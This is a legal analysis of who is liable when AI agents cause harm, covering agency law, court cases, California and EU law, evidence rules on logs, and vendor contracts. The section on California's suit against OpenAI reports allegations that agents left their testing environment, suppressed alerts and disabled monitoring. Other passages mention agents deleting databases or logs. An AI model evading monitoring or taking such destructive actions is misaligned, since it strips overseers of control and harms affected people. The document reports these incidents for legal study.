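A business can be bound by an offer that its AI agent makes without its knowledge. If a wholesaler lets an agent write to customers from its sales address and the agent offers a discount, a customer can reasonably assume that the wholesaler stands behind the offer. The wholesaler is bound even if it had excellent monitoring and discovered the mistake an hour after the customer accepted. But a customer usually can't enforce a price that they must know is a mistake, such as a 99% discount.

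Monitoring can extend the company's responsibility. If staff see the agent offering discounts and let it continue, they may have given it implied authority for the next discount. Monitoring can also give the company the knowledge that ratification requires. But a company that doesn't monitor can still be liable, because apparent authority does not depend on what the company knew, and ignorance will not help it against a negligence claim.

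Agency rules of this kind mostly concern contracts. The misdirected email instead raises the problem of vicarious liability, which can apply even if the company itself was not careless. The claimant must normally show that an employee committed a wrong in the course of the job. The requirement that an employee committed a wrong is hard to apply to software, because a program owes nobody a duty of care and so cannot be negligent. A court could ask whether the same email would have been careless if an employee had sent it. Or it could treat the email as the company's own act, without using vicarious liability.

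The second requirement may be easier for the customer to meet when the sender is an agent rather than a person. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable when an internal auditor published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 employees, because he was pursuing a grudge against the company rather than doing his job. An email agent that puts the wrong person's details in a reply to a customer is doing its assigned task, though badly. If a court accepts comparing the agent to an employee, the reply would count as ordinary work, and the company would be liable even if a reviewer had checked every other email that day.

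### *Moffatt* and *Mobley*

Commentators often cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) as proof that companies are liable for what their AI does. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot wrongly told him he could claim the lower fare after booking. Air Canada refused the refund and argued, among other things, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, rejected this argument and awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

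FKKS summarise the tribunal's reasoning as holding a company responsible for the information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so the tribunal also had to find that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The decision is therefore weaker authority for liability without fault than its reputation suggests. It also does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only answered questions. The company in the email case would probably do no better than Air Canada if it argued that its agent was responsible for the message. But the customer would still need a legal basis for a claim about the disclosure.

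*Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024) concerns software closer to an agent, and the defendant is the provider. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform and employers rejected him every time, once less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He alleges that the screening software discriminates by race, age and disability. The US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the main federal claims to proceed but dismissed his claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated intentionally.

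The federal statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. As the law blog Law and the Workplace (2024) explains, the court found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing them to interview. The legal agent here is Workday the company, not its software. The court also stressed that employers cannot escape liability by delegating hiring. An employer that used a screening agent without looking at its decisions could therefore still be liable, and the agent's provider might be too.

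The case began in 2023 but is still at an early stage. In its latest reported ruling, on 22 June 2026, the court mostly refused to dismiss new claims. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants outside the state because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. The judge also allowed a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities by using signs such as gaps in employment, but dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday denies that its tools make hiring decisions or consider protected traits.

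At these stages a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated or that Workday was anyone's agent. On 10 November, Workday asked the judge to stop applicants from suing as a group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of them. It also argues that recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

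An agent can have its deployer's permission to use an outside service but lack the service's own. In March 2026, in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the same federal court temporarily barred an AI shopping agent that logged in to customers' Amazon accounts at their request. The judge found that Amazon would probably be able to show that the agent had the customers' permission but not Amazon's, which could breach federal and Californian law on computer access. Perplexity, the provider, has appealed. If this reasoning survives, a company whose email agent queries an outside service could face a claim from that service even if the company had approved every step. The company could not detect the problem from its own permission settings, so someone would also have to check the terms of the services its agents use.

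### California's law on the autonomy defence

In California, defendants facing any of these claims can no longer argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Since 1 January 2026, AB 316, now *Civil Code section 1714.46*, has barred that defence for anyone who developed, modified or used the AI system alleged to have caused the harm, which includes both providers and deployers.

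The ban, which the law firm Baker Botts calls "narrow but targeted", does not require anyone to monitor an agent, and it does not make a deployer liable without fault. The customer in the email case still has to prove negligence or find another basis for the claim. The company may present evidence that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that another party, such as the provider, was partly at fault.

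The arguments AB 316 forbids may differ little from those it allows. A company cannot escape liability by arguing that the agent chose the recipient by itself. It can use nearly the same facts to argue that no reasonable company would have expected the product to choose a recipient outside the customer file, because the law allows arguments about foreseeability. That argument requires evidence of what the company knew about the product and how it tested it. AB 316 may therefore change the evidence companies have to bring more often than it changes who wins.

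### California's suit against OpenAI

California brought a different kind of claim over the Hugging Face break-in when it sued OpenAI's foundation and public benefit corporation in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two statutes, one against unfair competition and one against public nuisances. Everything in it is an allegation on which the court has not ruled.

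The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but developed them without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public, and that it ignored or missed signs that agents had left their testing environment. It also alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight while failing to follow its own policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI has told the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state also cites OpenAI's admission that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The state wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices at issue.

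The unfair competition claim is probably the most relevant to ordinary deployers. The state does not have to show what any individual lost, and part of the claim rests on the gap between what OpenAI said about its monitoring and what it did. A retailer that falsely tells customers a person checks every message could face the same kind of claim on a smaller scale, even if no message caused a problem.

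The nuisance claim is harder to predict. In California a public nuisance must affect a whole community or a considerable number of people, but the attack mainly affected one company. The state answers that almost anything connected to the internet could be at risk next time. Courts have traditionally applied nuisance law to things like pollution, and OpenAI can argue that a danger it has since addressed is no longer a nuisance.

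The two sides also disagree about the facts. According to the complaint, OpenAI became aware of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it, but OpenAI says its own responders made the connection. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes a further dispute over the state's subpoenas, which OpenAI allegedly answered with little more than public material and redacted messages.

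OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to reports OpenAI has published and safeguards it has strengthened since July. The first point resembles the tug owners' argument about custom, and has the same weakness if all the labs were too slow. The reports and safeguards may help OpenAI argue about what a court should order now, but they do little to show whether its monitoring was adequate in July.

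### When directors are personally at risk

Shareholders may also try to hold directors responsible for the company's losses. Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors have a duty of oversight named after the 1996 *Caremark* case. Shareholders must show either that the board made no genuine effort to set up a system for reporting important risks, or that it had such a system and consciously ignored what it revealed. The directors must have acted in bad faith, so carelessness is not enough. Shareholders normally sue on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company and not to the customer in the email case.

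Shareholders who sue directors for failing to oversee a risk usually lose. One important exception is *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), in which shareholders of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sued after contaminated products had killed three people. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case continue because the shareholders had plausibly alleged that the board had no system for overseeing food safety, the most critical risk for a company that makes only food. In 2022, a Delaware court dismissed a claim against directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to reach its customers, because weak oversight of cyber security did not by itself show bad faith.

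A retailer's email agent is unlikely to be central enough to the business for a *Caremark* claim. An insurer that lets agents decide most insurance claims is closer to Blue Bell, and its board would be unwise to go without reports on them. The second type of *Caremark* claim depends on warnings. If a security team tells the board that it has found unknown agents with access to customer accounts, and the directors knowingly do nothing, a shareholder who later sues has much better evidence of bad faith than if the team had reported nothing. A board can't safely avoid this risk by asking for no reports, because having no reporting system is the other way to breach the duty.

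Blycha and colleagues set a stricter standard, arguing that unapproved use of agents is now so widespread that directors ought to know about harm from it, whether or not they do. That fits Australian company law, their main source, under which a director can breach a duty through carelessness. In Delaware, showing that a director ought to have known would normally not be enough to make them liable.

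### Who should answer for the agent

Scholars disagree about how to divide responsibility, and two versions of the email case help to distinguish their positions. In version A, the provider's product asks for approval before sending customer data, but the company has switched that step off. In version B, the product has no approval step, and the provider replaced the underlying model the night before the email went out.

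The case for holding deployers responsible starts from their control over the setting. The company decides which records the agent can read, whom it can write to and whether to use it at all. Blycha and colleagues argue that a responsible director could not approve an agent without limits on its authority and a way to withdraw that authority, given how much harm an unreviewed agent can do at scale. On that view, the company is at fault in version A because it removed a limit, and in version B because it used a product without one. But Blycha and colleagues leave open whether deployers should be strictly liable, meaning liable without fault, and warn that strict liability would discourage the use of agents unless companies had practical ways to manage and insure the risk.

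This approach gives the injured customer an obvious defendant. It is less fair in version B if the company had tested the old model carefully and could not see that the provider had changed it. Holding the company responsible would still give it a reason to demand notice of such changes, though a small company may have little power to get it.

Yao puts more of the burden on design. Under his proposed "Reasonable Agent Standard", an agent must get confirmation before high-risk actions, show how certain its advice is and where it came from, check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep tamper-evident records. High-risk actions include irreversible ones and those that affect third parties, and disclosing a customer's details to a stranger is both. In version B, the lack of a confirmation step would count against the provider. In version A, much of the fault would move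 to the company, provided it understood the specific risk it was accepting. A general setting such as "send replies automatically" would not excuse the provider for everything that followed.

Yao also proposes that courts classify harmful steps by whether the agent was still pursuing the user's objective. If it was, he compares it to an independent contractor, who chooses how to do the job and whose client is generally not liable for those methods. If the agent had substituted its own aim, he compares it to an employee who abandons work for a private purpose. Responsibility then shifts from the user to the developer, for a defective design. The email agent was still trying to answer a customer, so the contractor comparison applies.

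One weakness of comparing an agent to a contractor is that a client can often escape liability because the victim can sue the contractor instead, whereas nobody can sue software. The comparison could also reward a company for exercising less control, when a law on monitoring should do the opposite. Yao partly avoids this by allowing courts to hold liable the "developer or deployer" that gave the agent its unrestricted abilities. That protects the employee who made the request in the email case, but leaves unclear how liability is divided between the company and its provider.

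*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts trace responsibility through the system instead of starting with one party. A court would treat the agent's pursuit of goals as a stand-in for intent, its ability to predict consequences as a stand-in for foresight, and its safety features as a stand-in for reasonable care. It would then draw a graph linking the agent's behaviour to the choices of developers, deployers and users. The aim is to find the people and companies whose decisions shaped what the agent did, so the software would not become a legal person.

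In version A the graph would lead from the email to the disabled approval step and the person at the company who disabled it. In version B it would lead to the provider's design and the change of model, with a second path to the company's decision to give the agent customer records. The graph describes the case better than a rule that always blames the same party, and it suits systems to which several companies contributed. But a judge could not determine from the graph whether the provider's share in version B is 60% or 90%.

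Mukherjee and Chang point to Roman law, which made slave owners fully liable for dealings they had directly ordered and otherwise often limited their liability to the value of a fund they had entrusted to the slave. A spending limit could similarly cap a company's liability for an agent that buys supplies at the amount the company had put under the agent's control. It would not help with the email, because the size of a fund is not a measure of the harm a disclosure causes.

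## Proof: what happens in a dispute when the records are missing

Whichever liability rule applies, the claimant in a civil case normally has to prove the facts the rule depends on. Defendants have to prove their defences, for example that the injured person was partly to blame. American and English courts ask whether a fact is more likely true than not, and some courts in continental Europe expect more certainty. If the evidence on a point is missing, the party who had to prove it loses that point.

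In the email case, the customer may be able to get a copy of the message from the person who received it. But the company or its provider holds the approval record, the agent's settings and the database query. If the log has no approval field, neither the customer nor the company can prove whether anyone checked the message.

Suppose ten customers sue over ten such emails, and the only dispute in each case is whether an employee read the email before it went out. An employee had read six of the emails.

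| Who has to prove it | Claims the company loses with full records | Claims it loses with no records |
|---|---|---|
| The customer must prove that nobody read the email | 4 | 0 |
| The company must prove that somebody did | 4 | 10 |

When there are no records, four customers with good claims get nothing under the first rule, while under the second the company pays for six emails it had checked. Real cases are less tidy, because employees can testify and a judge may be suspicious of a company that lacks a record it would normally keep.

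Negligence claims follow the first rule. Compensation claims for breaches of the GDPR are closer to the second. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, that the organisation controlling the data must prove that its security measures were appropriate. A month later it ruled on a German electronics shop that had handed one customer's documents to another. It held that the mistake alone did not show that the shop's measures were inadequate, and that the customer still had to prove some damage. A company whose agent sends an email to the wrong person can therefore defend itself, but it needs evidence of its controls.

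The burden of proof also moves to the deployer when it has paid the customer and tries to recover the money from the provider, because the deployer is then the claimant. If the provider replaced the underlying model the night before the email went out, the deployer has to prove that the model changed and that the change caused the error. It would need the version number for each run and comparable runs from before the change, and the provider may hold those records.

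### The revised Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, makes proof easier for some injured people, mainly in claims against software makers. Under the directive, a manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

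The Directive covers products placed on the market or first put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, which would have left products launched on that day under neither the old law nor the new one. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap. Member states have to write the rules into national law. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an August survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that three of the 27 had done so and five had made no known progress. If a state is late, an injured person generally cannot rely on the Directive directly against a private company.

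The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product whether a customer installs it or rents it over the internet. Its recitals, which set out the reasons for the rules, treat AI providers as manufacturers and state that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The Directive does not cover free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

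An ordinary deployer is not on the list of possible defendants.

| Company | Liable under the Directive? |
|---|---|
| Provider that develops the agent | Yes, as manufacturer |
| Company that sells another firm's agent under its own brand | Yes, as manufacturer |
| Maker of the underlying model | Yes, if the provider built the model into the agent and a defect in it made the agent defective |
| Importer or authorised representative in the EU | Yes, if the manufacturer is outside the EU |
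| Distributor | Only if it fails to identify its supplier or a liable company in the EU within a month of a request |
| Deployer that builds an agent for its own use | Yes, as manufacturer |
| Deployer that substantially modifies an agent and puts it into service | Yes, as manufacturer of the modified agent |
| Deployer that uses a bought agent as sold | No |

Connecting an agent to new tools could count as a substantial modification. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, to qualify the change must alter the agent's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and must create or increase a hazard. A provider that sells a general-purpose agent has probably foreseen that customers will connect it to email, but may not have foreseen that a customer would connect it to a boiler.

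Only individuals can claim under the Directive, or someone who takes over their rights, such as an insurer that has paid them. They can claim for death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property not used exclusively for work, and for the loss or corruption of data not used for work. They cannot claim for financial loss, a breach of privacy or discrimination alone. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) summarises this as making a company that sells an agent under its own brand liable for harm to people but not for lost money.

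The Directive therefore covers the misdirected email only if it caused a recognised psychological injury, and it does not cover the deleted company databases described earlier. A home user whose agent deleted the family photographs could claim, but may have no financial loss to recover if a free backup exists.

### A log withheld and a log that never existed

Suppose a landlord buys an agent to run the hot water in a block of flats, and one night the water is so hot that it scalds a tenant. Under the Directive, the tenant can sue the agent's provider as its manufacturer, and must prove that the agent was defective, that they were injured and that the defect caused the injury. A claim against the landlord would have to rest on national law, such as negligence.

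If the tenant's claim is plausible, the court must order the provider to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the provider to present the evidence in an understandable form, which may mean compiling a new document, so handing over raw logs may not be enough. Reed Smith notes that this goes well beyond what some national courts have been used to ordering.

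The court then presumes that the agent was defective if the provider fails to disclose the evidence, if the tenant shows that the agent breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if the tenant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the injury. Even if water at a dangerous temperature looks like an obvious malfunction, the tenant still has to show that the agent, not the caretaker, changed the setting, which may be impossible if both used the same account.

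What a missing log does to the provider's case depends on why it is missing.

| What happened to the log | Effect in the tenant's claim against the provider |
|---|---|
| It exists, and the provider withholds it despite the order | The court presumes a defect |
| It never existed, although the law required the product to be able to keep one | The court presumes a defect if the tenant proves the breach and the rule was meant to prevent this kind of harm |
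| It never existed, and no law required it | No presumption on this ground |
| It existed, but the provider deleted it before the claim | The Directive does not deal with this expressly; national law may |
| Only the landlord has it | The provider has nothing to withhold; national law decides whether the landlord must produce it |

The recitals mention the second situation, a product without the logging function that the law requires. For agents, that requirement will come mainly from the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which will not apply before December 2027. Most agents will therefore be in the third row for now, and a provider that records nothing will be better placed in a dispute than one that records everything and refuses to disclose it.

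Even a presumption of defect may not be enough for a claim to succeed. The court presumes that the defect caused the injury only if the injury is of a kind typical of that defect. Scalding is typical of faulty temperature control, but a provider could argue that it is not typical of a missing log.

The court also presumes a defect, or its causal role, if the tenant shows that it is likely and that proving it is excessively difficult despite disclosure, for instance because the tenant would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. A missing log might help to show the difficulty, but the tenant still needs some evidence that the defect or its causal role is likely, such as similar complaints from other buildings. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for this test, according to Reed Smith, and courts may have to decide whether the Directive allows it.

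The provider can rebut each of these presumptions, but it needs records to do so, and it may need them years later. A claimant has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible, normally up to a limit of ten years after the product's launch. An audit log deleted after 180 days would be unavailable for most of that period.

### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have added

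In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law for claims based on fault, which include most claims against deployers. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal and formally did so that October. The Commission's stated reason was that the EU institutions were unlikely to agree, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

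The proposed text in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496* would have let courts order deployers of high-risk systems, which it called "users", to disclose or preserve evidence, in some cases before the injured person had sued. If a deployer disobeyed during a lawsuit, the court would have presumed the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. Like those in the Product Liability Directive, the rules would have applied only to evidence at the defendant's disposal, so they would not have covered logs that were never kept.

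The proposal also covered monitoring directly. Suppose a company used an agent to screen job applicants and ignored the provider's instructions on monitoring it. A rejected applicant who proved this would have established fault. The court would then have presumed that the fault caused the agent's decision, provided that the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the rejection and that the rejection caused the applicant's loss. This presumption would have helped applicants most where the company had let the agent continue after warning signs. It would have helped less with a first error, because failing to watch an agent does not obviously influence what it decides.

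The disclosure rule would not have covered agents that are not high-risk, such as the email agent. The presumption would have applied to them only if the court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove.

The argument over the withdrawal returned to the European Parliament in October 2026. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed reluctance among national governments and said the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already covered certain aspects of liability. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, had argued in an interview that fines under the Act may punish a company without compensating its victims. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, responded to calls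 for a new law by saying the AI Act was already a full rulebook.

Benifei has the stronger argument on compensation. The AI Act gives injured people no right to sue, and the Product Liability Directive does not cover ordinary deployers or most of the losses that office agents cause. But the politicians calling for a new law mostly talk about AI companies, and a law aimed only at those companies would not do what the 2022 proposal would have done about deployers.

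### Lost logs in American courts

American courts have separate rules for evidence that a party has lost or destroyed. The duty to preserve evidence comes from case law and begins when a party reasonably anticipates a lawsuit, which can be well before anyone files one. A lawyer's letter normally triggers this duty, and an angry message might too if it describes real harm or demands compensation.

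In federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what happens when electronic information is lost. The Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) lists three findings that a court must make before it can act:

- the party should have preserved the information because it anticipated litigation;
- it failed to take reasonable steps to do so;
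- nobody can restore or replace the information through further disclosure.

If the loss of a log has harmed the other side's case, the judge can order measures no stronger than necessary to repair the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the missing log. The judge can tell the jury to presume that the log was unfavourable to the party that lost it, or decide the whole case against that party, only if the party is found to have intended to deprive the other side of the evidence.

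Courts did not always require intent. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal *Judicature*, lists several federal appeals courts that had allowed such a presumption for carelessness. A later article, *Amended Rule 37(e)*, also in *Judicature*, explains that federal judges can no longer use their inherent powers or state law to avoid the rule. State courts have their own rules, so a customer who sues in one may face a different test.

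Rule 37(e) applies only to lost records, so it does not cover a company that never recorded the approval. A company is also safe if it routinely deleted records before a lawsuit was foreseeable. If it kept deleting them afterwards, it may have failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, though JD Supra notes that these steps need not be perfect. A company that deliberately destroys records to keep them from the other side risks the harshest measures.

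### A log deleted after 30 days

Suppose the company's system deletes each entry in the agent's log after 30 days, and the agent sends the misdirected email on day 0.

| | Customer complains on day 20 | Customer complains on day 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Log of the email | Exists for ten more days | Gone since day 30 |
| Duty to preserve | Covers this log, if the complaint makes a lawsuit reasonably foreseeable | Covers only what still exists |
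| Company lets automatic deletion continue | The court can repair the harm to the customer's case; harsher measures require intent | No measures for the lost log, but newer relevant entries disappear every day |
| Employee deletes the remaining logs by hand the next day | Strong evidence of intent | Strong evidence of intent, but only for the newer logs |

Once the complaint arrives on day 20, the company should suspend automatic deletion of the relevant logs. If it forgets, the loss may do little harm, because the mail server or the provider may have a copy. A court is unlikely to treat a forgotten setting as intent to destroy evidence, but it may infer intent if the legal department asked for the change and somebody decided not to make it.

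If the complaint arrives on day 45, the company can usually defend the loss of the original entry. It still has the agent's current settings and the log from day 15 onwards, which may show whether the agent repeated the mistake. Each day the company waits to save that log, it loses another day of entries.

The answer for day 45 changes if the company had an earlier warning. If another recipient threatened to sue on day 12, or a monitor flagged the email on day 2 and an employee passed it to the company's lawyers, the duty to preserve the log could have begun while the log still existed. If an agent with permission to delete logs cleared them after the complaint, the company would probably have failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, but a court would have to decide whether anyone at the company intended the deletion.

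The same timetable looks worse for a retailer in the EU. Deleting the log after 30 days may be lawful, and even good privacy practice, but the GDPR still requires the retailer to prove that its security was appropriate. Without the log, it would have to rely on its policies, settings and other records.

### Whether monitoring creates liability

These rules give a company some reason to prefer knowing less. Courts can order it to produce its logs, and an alert in those logs shows what it knew and when. Learning of a problem can also trigger duties, such as preserving evidence and reporting a data breach within the GDPR's 72-hour deadline. A company that records nothing has no records to preserve or disclose. What a company says about its agents can also be used against it, as in California's complaint against OpenAI, which relies partly on the company's own admissions about losing control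 of its agents.

Ignorance is a weak defence when reasonable care required the company to look. In *Carroll Towing*, the barge's owner could not excuse leaving it empty by saying that nobody aboard had noticed the danger. A company that gives an agent access to customer records and never checks the agent's messages has the same problem, provided the claimant can show that checking would have prevented the harm.

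Records can also clear a company. A log might show that the agent took the wrong address from a form the customer had filled in, that an employee had checked the message, or that the agent sent 400 other emails without making the same mistake. OpenAI's internal records are probably its best evidence in its dispute with California over who traced the break-in to its agents.

Which argument is stronger depends on the rule.

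| Rule | Does knowing less protect the deployer? |
|---|---|
| Negligence | Rarely in principle, because what the company should have known counts; sometimes in practice, because the customer has to prove carelessness and cause |
| Apparent authority | No, because what the outsider could reasonably believe decides the matter |
| Ratification | Often, because the company must have known what it was accepting |
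| Punitive damages in California | Sometimes, because the claimant may have to prove conscious disregard of others' rights or safety |
| Directors' duty of oversight in Delaware | Only partly, because having no reporting system can itself be a breach |
| GDPR compensation | No, because the company has to prove that its security was appropriate |
| Product Liability Directive, for a deployer that built its own agent | Sometimes, unless the law required the agent to keep a log |
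| Rule 37(e) | Yes, because it does not punish a company for records it never made |

The case for knowing less is therefore strongest where a rule requires actual knowledge or applies only to records that exist, and weakest where the company has to prove that it took care. A company cannot choose which rule an injured person will rely on, and one email can lead to a negligence claim in one country and a GDPR claim in another.

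Most of the risk comes from ignoring a warning rather than recording it, but the argument also treats the two as a single risk. If a monitor flags a misdirected email and an employee stops the agent within the hour, the log proves that the company knew and that it acted. If nobody opens the alert and the agent sends 40 more, the log gives the customers who received them written proof that the company could have prevented their loss.

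## Contracts and insurance: who bears the loss

A deployer that has compensated a customer, or lost its own data, will usually try to recover the loss from the provider or an insurer. What it can recover depends on the terms it accepted beforehand. The law firm Penningtons, in *AI liability enters the real world*, expects contracts to remain the main way businesses divide responsibility for AI, with negligence claims covering what the contracts do not.

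### How a software contract divides the loss

Four kinds of contract term matter most after an error. A warranty is a promise about the product, and the customer has a claim if the supplier breaks that promise. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's costs when an outsider sues. An exclusion removes certain kinds of loss from any claim, and a liability cap limits the total amount a party can recover.

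*Agentic AI* (February 2026), a guide by the law firm Clifford Chance, finds little help for the customer in suppliers' usual contract terms. Suppliers usually provide software "as is" and disclaim responsibility for its accuracy. Their indemnities mostly cover claims that the product infringes someone's intellectual property, so they don't help a company whose agent has placed the wrong order or unfairly rejected a job applicant. Contracts also tend to exclude lost profits, lost data and indirect losses, and to cap liability for other losses at the fees the customer has paid.

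Lawyers wrote these terms for software that worked under human direction. If such a program failed, the customer often lost little more than the use of it, so a refund was roughly fair. When an agent misprices a product or deletes a code repository, the customer loses profits or data, and the contract excludes liability for both.

Suppose a company pays $100,000 a year for an agent, and the agent deletes a database. Restoring it costs $200,000, and the company loses $1 million in revenue in the meantime. The contract excludes lost revenue, so the company can claim only the $200,000 restoration cost. The contract also caps the provider's liability at one year's fees, so the company can recover $100,000, or about 8% of its $1.2 million loss.

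| Terms | Most the company can recover | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Lost revenue excluded, cap of one year's fees | $100,000 | 8% |
| Lost revenue included, cap of one year's fees | $100,000 | 8% |
| Lost revenue excluded, cap of three years' fees | $200,000 | 17% |
| Lost revenue included, cap of three years' fees | $300,000 | 25% |
| Lost revenue and the cost of lost data both excluded | $0 | 0% |

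A company that gets the exclusion removed but leaves the cap unchanged gains nothing. Tripling the cap alone helps, but the company needs both changes to recover even a quarter of its loss.

All these figures assume that the supplier broke the contract, which may be hard to show. Bristows' *Spotlight on Agentic AI*, another law firm's guide, says that English law implies a promise of reasonable care and skill, which contracts often replace with a promise to follow good industry practice. Both promises cover how the supplier built and maintained the agent, so a carefully built agent can delete a database without any breach. Suppliers usually refuse to guarantee accuracy, because the industry accepts that AI makes mistakes. Even if the supplier broke its promise, the customer has to prove that the breach caused the deletion, which may be difficult because an AI system may not behave the same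 way twice. If the company in the example has a 30% chance of proving both points, its $100,000 claim is worth about $30,000 on average, before legal costs.

Courts may not enforce all of these terms. Some countries forbid suppliers from excluding certain liabilities, such as liability for death caused by negligence. Bristows also notes that English judges are reluctant to interpret a contract in a way that reduces a party's main obligation to a "mere declaration of intent". That argument is strongest for highly autonomous agents, since a clause requiring the customer to check every action makes little sense for a product sold to work unsupervised. According to Reworked, a trade publication, no court has yet tested such terms against specific facts.

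### What customers agree to

OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, make customers responsible for "actions [agents] take and content they share on your behalf". Customers must also provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing what the agents do. If an agent makes a payment, the customer must monitor its own accounts and promptly report errors to the bank.

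The same document is much less definite about records. Administrators on the Enterprise plan "may be able to" see logs of how staff use ChatGPT. Because of that wording, a customer that found a tool call missing from its logs would struggle to show that OpenAI had broken a promise.

OpenAI's older *Business Terms*, for example, cap liability at the fees for the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits. If OpenAI breaches its security commitments, the exclusion no longer applies, but the cap still does unless there was gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Customers that build applications on OpenAI's models must also indemnify OpenAI against outsiders' claims about those applications. If the company in the email case had built its agent on OpenAI's models, and the person whose details leaked sued OpenAI, the company might have to pay for that claim too. OpenAI now refers to a Services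 Agreement, which may differ.

Under the older terms, a customer that cancels the day after an incident could also lose OpenAI's copy of the evidence before it can begin arbitration. When the contract ends, OpenAI promises to "delete all Customer Content from our systems within 30 days", unless the law requires it to keep the content. The parties must try for up to 60 days to settle a dispute informally before either can begin arbitration.

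Other providers use similar terms. ConductAtlas, an archive of terms of service, quotes a clause from Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, that caps its liability at 12 months of fees. xAI's enterprise terms hold the customer responsible for "any and all actions taken by Customer or its Permitted Users" in its accounts. That clause does not mention agents, but xAI could argue that it covers an agent working through an employee's account. According to the website State of AI, the law firm Jones Walker found that 88% of AI vendors cap liability at subscription fees. The figure is second-hand, but it is consistent with Bristows' description of 100% of annual fees as a common cap.

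Some software companies go further. PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'* quotes terms in which Docker, a maker of developer tools, disclaims liability for agents' actions "regardless of whether such actions were authorized, anticipated, or foreseeable". The terms also require customers to defend Docker against outsiders' claims about those actions. PromptArmor sells alerts about such changes to vendors' terms, so it has reason to choose striking examples.

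### Why providers offer tools instead of liability

The administrative tools described earlier give deployers more ways to watch agents, but contracts do not give them a matching right to compensation. Some terms make compensation depend on whether the customer used safety features or applied oversight. OpenAI's intellectual property indemnity does not apply if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use any relevant citation, filtering or safety features". According to PromptArmor, the data software company Splunk appears to accept liability for defects in its AI features and for its own gross negligence, while customers cover claims caused by their failure to apply the required oversight. These terms suggest that the tools take the place of provider liability, but that is an inference, and providers present the tools as safety features.

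Providers have several reasons for limiting their liability. Jason Barnwell, chief legal officer of the contract software company Agiloft, told Reworked that the terms come from the standard approach to business software, and that disclaimers about outputs are more explicit because outputs are probabilistic. Providers also can't see what a customer has connected to an agent or what a mistake there would cost. And one bad update can affect many customers at once. If it cost 1,000 customers $1.2 million each, the provider could owe $1.2 billion without a cap, but at most $100 million with a cap of $100,000 per customer.

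As in the two versions of the email case, the argument about control is convincing when the customer has switched off an approval step, but much weaker when the provider has changed the model. The argument about scale justifies some cap on liability, but not necessarily one set at a year's fees, since a provider could sell more protection at a higher price.

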